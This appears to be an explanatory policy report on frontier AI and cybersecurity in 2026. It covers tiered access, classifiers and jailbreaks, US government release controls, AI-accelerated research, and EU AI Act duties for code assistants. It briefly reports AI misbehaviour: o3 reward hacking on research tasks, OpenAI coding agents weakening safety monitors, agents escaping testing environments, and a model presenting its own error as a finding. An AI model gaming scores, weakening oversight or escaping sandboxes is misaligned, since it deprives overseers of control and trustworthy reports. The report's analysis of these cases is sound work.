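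These thresholds leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Words such as "reasonably" and "many" have no agreed measure, and a developer loses money if it decides that its model has crossed a threshold.

### Refusals, monitoring and tiered access

Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this has limits because defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities. A model that refused every request to find them would be useless to the people who fix them. But if a model accepts plausible explanations for such requests, attackers can get its help by lying, as they did with Claude Code in the espionage campaign.

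Many providers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Account monitoring looks for patterns over a longer period, such as a series of innocent-looking tasks that add up to an attack. Because monitoring requires records, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), although the policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers.

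Tiered access gives different users different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but on some topics the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

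According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. For example, if the safeguards trigger in 40,000 of a million sessions (4%) and attackers account for 100 of the million, then 99.75% of the interrupted sessions are legitimate even if the safeguards catch every attacker. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

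The arrangement continued with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic invites cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that early tests showed a 55% drop in the number of requests the new Fable blocked. Anthropic says the protection has not become weaker. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones, but a lower block rate alone does not establish that.

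Attackers may get around tiered access by using a verified organisation's account or by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. It had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

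### The US government steps in

On 2 June 2026, a week before those releases, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

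A model that could only write code could be a covered frontier model under the order if it were good enough at hacking, because the order's test does not depend on generality. EU law might treat the same model as narrow.

Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used its export control powers to direct Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis had listed export control as a possible issue for Codex.

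The directive did not specify the danger. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic first understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular code base and fix its flaws, which would be an ordinary request to a programming assistant.

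Anthropic then gave other models the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government could repeat the test because they had the report and Anthropic had named the models. On this evidence, attackers could already get everything the reported bypass gave them elsewhere.

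The models returned with tighter safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

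OpenAI avoided a similar order by accepting a request and, on 26 June, limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

| Government action | Date in 2026 | Legally binding? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for covered frontier models | 2 June | No | Reportedly complete in August, but unpublished |
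| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Yes | Lifted on 30 June |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | 26 June | No | Approval for a broad launch reported on 8 July |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Reported on 3 December | Apparently not | Unclear whether every company complied |

### Is this licensing?

Critics at think tanks on both sides of US politics call the result a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as involuntary preapproval labelled as voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

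The process resembles licensing in that OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unnamed models, which would make the resemblance closer. But an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria and a way to appeal, and this process has neither. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of licensing for that reason.

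Companies can't easily plan for rules they cannot read. Writing for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple computing or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether they face a review. The EU's 10^23 FLOP test shows that such a number is convenient but crude.

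### The cryptography findings

By December the government's concern had spread from released models to research inside the companies. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, so fixing it means replacing the method everywhere rather than patching a single program.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

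On 2 December the NSA advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The next day the New York Times reported that, weeks earlier, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei adds that Google had also reported unexpected progress, and that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

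Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the official US post-quantum standards were unaffected. They are moving their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They did not announce a pause, but they have restricted access to the research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

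A rule about releases would not have covered this case, because the companies had not yet released the models that found the weaknesses. The government could have controlled only the research and the security of the results. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the results.

### The case for control before release

The argument for letting a government hold back a model depends on three claims: that the model adds to what attackers can already do, that attackers would benefit before defenders could protect themselves, and that control would keep the ability from attackers long enough to matter.

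Whether a model adds to attackers' abilities depends on what they already have, including other models. Mythos 5 without safeguards probably does, if Anthropic's account of its abilities is roughly right, but the Fable 5 bypass probably doesn't. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that would make this difference explicit by scoring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure.

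The claim about timing is strongest for organisations that are slow to update. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers may find the flaw while all 1,000 are exposed. If the software's maker gets the model 40 days earlier, writes a fix in ten days and persuades 800 hospitals to install it in the next 30, only 200 are still exposed when attackers get the model. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A head start of weeks helps much less with encryption. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses expect to need until 2027 to replace it in their own systems.

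The same example supports the main objection, that defenders need these tools too. The lead helps the hospitals only because the software's maker has the model. The companies also made this point in their August letter, arguing that AI already gives defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The June directive took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders for two weeks, and from some partners for longer. Tiered access avoids that mistake but favours large organisations that can pass verification. The executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This would address the problem if officials follow through.

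Finding weaknesses early can favour defenders. In July Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already choosing replacements for the old ones. Green's view assumes that some of the hard problems the new methods rely on will remain hard to solve.

The claim that control can last is the weakest of the three. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it), users can remove its safeguards and no provider can cut off their access. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes weights, matched Fable 5 on the Amazon examples, but those examples were easy and do not show that open models equal Mythos 5. Still, if open models reach a given level some months after the leading American ones, holding back an American model delays wider access to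 that level of ability by at most those months. Holding the model back longer would mainly hurt the company that complied, and RANE warns that the restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors.

That leaves a case for short delays during which defenders have the model and use it, and a much weaker case for withdrawing a model that is already public. The June directive was also poorly matched to the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for any user but the directive covered only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could lawfully have kept access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need such checks.

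The legal basis for government control over releases is also uncertain. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully require approval for new models unless an existing or new statute authorized it. Export law lets the Commerce Department control technology that leaves the country, but using it to decide when Americans may have a product stretches that authority. Requests are harder to challenge in court because a company that agrees to one has no order to contest.

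Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both criticize how the government acted in June but accept that it may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government had to disclose them and courts could review them, with a possible override by Congress.

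## Use in machine-learning research

Controls on releasing a model don't stop its developer from using it internally. AI companies now use their newest code models to build the next ones. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues noted that Codex might speed up model-building by writing routine machine-learning code. Current agents can also start a training run, monitor it overnight and report the result.

Suppose a team wants to know whether removing duplicate files from the training data would improve a code model. Someone has to choose this idea over dozens of others and write a program that finds the duplicates. The team then has to train one model with the duplicates and one without, watch both runs for faults, and judge whether a one-point difference on a benchmark is real. An agent may be good at writing the program and bad at judging the result, so researchers measure performance on these tasks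 separately.

### Writing code and running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers, gives the most detailed figures. It estimates how often agents finish a delegated task without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

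Success also depends on the task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, which may explain part of the gap. Monitoring may also be easier to score well on, because if most runs have no fault, an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be right.

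OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the improvement since March could come from people learning what agents do well. The time bands are also estimates of human effort, not measurements of people doing the same tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company judged success at that time. A separate AI agent classified researchers' sessions, and the analysis excluded those with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since agents working alone still failed at most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the description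 fits only if the agents are closely supervised.

Researchers use agents far more than they did at the start of the year. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. By October the figure was $2,400, which matches Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). However, running time and spending measure activity rather than results, so an agent stuck on a task for six hours adds to both.

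Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and The Rundown AI notes that it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that someone chose to delegate.

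### Choosing what to try

OpenAI's September report sorted agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. But the report counted tokens, which can understate the importance of planning, since deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. Interviews with researchers are more informative. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

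Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement directly in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

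With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. A 60% score means about 55 correct choices, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Any score between roughly 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. The test therefore gives little reason to think that the newer models have worse judgement than the older ones, or that any of them can pick good proposals.

Agents do much better when they can try an idea and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic and look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

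The two results are compatible. All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could test many methods and keep the one with the best score, without knowing in advance which would work. The proposals in *TASTE*, however, did not include results. Poor judgement matters less when experiments take little time and compute and the score is reliable than when a single experiment ties up thousands of chips for weeks, so that the team can try only a few ideas.

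### Judging results

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Human graders applied the same standards they use for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

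Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in a second round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious fault in a system that has to judge whether its own experiment succeeded.

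Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI but doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at OpenAI or Anthropic. Its test still has an advantage over the companies' figures, because people graded the finished work against a standard that predates the models.

### Felt and measured speed

Researchers who use agents believe agents make them much faster. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Such answers show how much people value a tool, but people can badly misjudge how much time it saves.

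*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

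METR (2026) published an update in February, based on tools from late 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The trial had also become hard to run. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removed the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

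METR separately analyzed records of its own staff's sessions with coding agents and estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times. The analysis had no control group, and people choose tasks that suit agents, including some they would otherwise have skipped. The range is also too wide to show how much faster the staff worked overall. The slowdown measured in the 2025 trial is out of date for current agents, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

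Another approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

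METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

The guess about the cause is less certain than the measurement, because this was not a controlled experiment and Anthropic's computing power and staff also changed during the period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The index also covers well-specified tasks, where models are strongest.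 Models' capabilities may become even harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Code that runs but invalidates the result

A bug in an experiment can be harder to notice than a bug in a shop's website, which usually leads to a complaint sooner or later. The experiment may only produce a wrong number, and nobody knows what the right number would have been. If the wrong number makes their results look better, the researchers have little reason to look for a mistake.

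A common error of this kind is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. Suppose an agent has to train a model to solve programming problems and then test it on problems it has not seen. It has 5,000 problems, and it adds a reworded copy of each to get more training data:

```python
problems = load("problems.csv")             # 5,000 problems
problems += [reword(p) for p in problems]   # now 10,000
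random.shuffle(problems)
train, test = problems[:8000], problems[8000:]
```

Suppose a coding agent adds reworded copies of problems to a dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. The program runs without an error and no problem appears word for word in both sets, but about 80% of the test problems have a reworded version in the training set. If the model solves 95% of those problems and 50% of the others, it scores 86% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50), although its success rate on new problems is only 50%.

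If an older method scored 55% on properly separated data, the team would conclude that the new method was 31 points better, when it was actually five points worse. Dividing the data first and rewording only the training problems prevents this error. A reviewer who checks each line separately could easily miss it, because the lines are individually correct but in the wrong order.

Human researchers also make leakage errors. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. These are only the known cases, so they don't show how often researchers make such errors. In one field, the prediction of civil wars, complex models had seemed to outperform a much older statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

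Good data on how often agents fail are scarce, and the available figures measure slightly different things. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) examined an early system that ran whole research projects. Coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments, and some of the others gave flawed or misleading results. The models behind that system are now old, and an experiment that stops is less dangerous than one that finishes with a wrong answer. METR's figure of at least 30% for reward hacking by o3 on machine-learning research tasks is more relevant, since each hack produced a score that did not reflect real work.

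Current models still make silent errors. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra counted these failures correctly but presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own mistake had caused them.

Even a low rate of silent errors can do a lot of damage, because researchers pick out the experiments that appear to succeed. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 20 really work, and silent errors make 2% of the other 980 look successful. The team then sees about 40 successes, half of them false. If agents let the team test more ideas, and the extra ones are less promising on average, the share of false successes grows even if the error rate stays the same.

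Repeating an experiment with independently written code catches many of these errors, but it takes time and computing power. A burst of AI-generated results can require a lot of checking. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results in October, and within a day had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can settle such questions with a proof checker, but there is no equivalent for an experiment with leaked data. A search for near-duplicates would, however, find the error in the example above.

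Errors can also affect the systems that are supposed to keep research safe. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

### The argument that progress will feed on itself

Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes. AI that helps to build better AI in this way is called recursive self-improvement. The argument for a rapid acceleration has three premises:

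1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research produces AI that is better at research.
3. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds the process back.

If all three hold strongly enough, each generation of models shortens the time to the next. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive reading of METR's findings at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

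METR's estimate is the best evidence for the first premise. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software, so the growth rates of the two add up. If software normally supplies half of all progress and hardware continues at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

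Software progress in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

**software progress = √labour × √experiment computing**

If computing for experiments is fixed, tripling software progress requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The closeness of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's trial showed how unreliable such reports can be.

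The second premise depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better models add research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. Suppose that doubling a model's capability takes 12 months and also doubles the effective research effort. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes nine months and the one after that takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. A year of faster progress at one company cannot establish which case applies in the long run.

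The main objection to the third premise is that computing power limits how many experiments can be run. An agent can write 100 experiments in an afternoon, but they still have to run on chips. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company's computing supply had also grown.

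The strength of this objection depends on how easily labour can replace computing. Cotra's formula assumes it can do so fairly well. Demirer and colleagues found that AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If labour replaced experiment computing equally poorly, even unlimited labour would raise software progress by only 26% under the same simplified formula. The doubling at Anthropic would then need some other explanation.

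Supporters of the feedback argument can reply that better researchers waste less computing because they choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models first and catch bugs before a long run begins. They can also point out that METR looked for limits and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an imminent limit, but a bottleneck often becomes visible only after the stages before it have sped up.

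Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

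The point about society does not directly weaken the feedback argument, because an AI company can change its own research practices quickly even if hospitals and courts take decades to change theirs. The chasm is a more serious problem because it bears on the first two premises. If agents improve only at tasks with a reliable score, they may produce models that score ever higher but are still poor at choosing problems and judging results. Supporters can answer that much of AI research does have a score, and that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers beat experienced people on such problems. But Anthropic had already decided which ten failures to work on and how to measure them.

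The first premise therefore has good support for well-specified work. The whole argument remains unproven, mainly because nobody has shown that labour can keep making up for limited computing power or that models with better scores have better research judgement. Neither gap is a reason to assume progress will slow.

### Whether the law reaches a model used only inside a laboratory

Most AI rules apply when a company sells a product or makes it available to others. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers can avoid many of them. The table separates existing laws from proposals.

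| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on internal research models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Excludes most research before release |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Large developers must assess the risks of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's law |
| Waiting period for stronger models | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | Would delay their use in building the next model |
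| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Would pause advanced development |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Stated priority of one of the bill's sponsors | Would prohibit AI that builds better AI |

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, so a model that its developer also plans to sell does not qualify. Article 2(8) is more useful to a company because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

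Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for models should not apply to a company's use of its own model if that use is "purely internal", is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. An agent that only sorts a company's meeting notes clearly meets these conditions. An agent that writes much of the training code for the company's next commercial model is a harder case. One could argue that its use is essential because the product depends on it. The company could reply that customers receive the new model, and that the agent is just a tool used to make it, like a compiler. The recital doesn't settle this, and although courts can use a recital as guidance, it cannot create a duty by itself.

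Geography also limits the Act's reach. The leading American companies do much of their research outside the EU, and a model they never offer in the EU has not reached its market.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, and puts its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

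California's law requires companies to assess and disclose these risks, but companies do not need permission to use a model internally, and the law does not limit how much of the next model AI may build. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the usual 15 days in California.

Older laws may apply when an internal model affects people outside the company. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court to order safeguards. A state can bring such a lawsuit only after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor way to control research that stays inside the laboratory.

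Companies also set their own limits. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Companies have an interest in deciding that they are still below such thresholds. Under SB 53, the state can enforce a threshold only if the company includes it in the framework the law requires.

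Leaders of the main companies have asked for stronger rules. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which a developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. The wait would give the evaluators time to find faults, such as a tendency to weaken monitoring, before the model influenced its successor. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so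 the delay to research would be shorter than the wait.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests that a wait that applied to one model would probably shift much of the research to others. That would still serve Amodei's purpose if the other models were weaker and better understood, but it would delay overall progress by less than the length of the wait.

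Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

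Even the narrower ban would need a careful definition. A researcher who accepted Codex's suggestion for a data-loading function in 2022 was using AI to help build AI, so a ban that covered such help would prohibit programming assistants in every AI laboratory. If it covered only research without any human involvement, it would miss current practice, in which agents do much of the work and a person approves the result. Lawmakers would have to set a limit between these extremes, for example on the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's 26% is one such measure, but it depends partly on the model's own ratings, so a regulator could hardly rely on it.

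## What the EU AI Act requires of code models and assistants

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company puts a model or product on the European market. A programming assistant often involves several companies, each with different duties. Suppose a model company trains a large code model and sells access to it. An editor company, which makes software for writing code, builds an assistant on that model and sells it under its own brand. A bank then buys the assistant for its developers.

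### One product, three roles

A provider develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The model company is therefore the provider of the model, and the editor company is the provider of the assistant, which counts as an AI system. The bank is a deployer because it uses an AI system in its professional activity.

| Company | Role | Main duties | Supervisor |
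|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; more for the largest models | AI Office |
| Editor company | Provider of an AI system | Telling people they are dealing with an AI; marking some of its output | National authority |
| Bank | Deployer | Staff's AI literacy; more if it uses a high-risk system | National authority |

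The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It also enforces the transparency rules for an assistant if the same company provides the underlying model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two assistants with identical functions can therefore have different supervisors. OpenAI answers to the AI Office for both its models and its Codex agent, while the editor company in the example answers to an authority in a member state.

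A company's role can change with what it does. If the bank builds its own assistant on the model and gives it to staff under the bank's name, the bank becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the editor company becomes the provider of the model itself if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the editor company sells a product built on the model there anyway.

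The editor company must design its assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, the European Commission (2026) applies this duty to coding agents but not to autocomplete, which it does not regard as interacting directly with the user. It also exempts chat assistants available only to professional developers, who can easily recognise that an AI is making the suggestions.

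An agent may also deal with people who never chose to use it. If the bank's agent posts a question to the volunteers who maintain a public package, it should disclose that it is an AI acting for the bank.

The bank has the fewest duties. The literacy requirement concerns how well its staff understand the AI they use, and its other duties apply only to particular uses. A programmer who uses the assistant for a hobby has no deployer duties, but one who uses it for freelance work does.

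### What every model provider must do

The model company's duties depend on whether its model is general-purpose, which for a code model depends largely on what it can do outside programming. If it is, Article 53 imposes four duties, which have applied since August 2025:

- **Technical documentation** for the AI Office and national authorities, which they can request. It covers the model's design, training data, test results, computing use and energy consumption.
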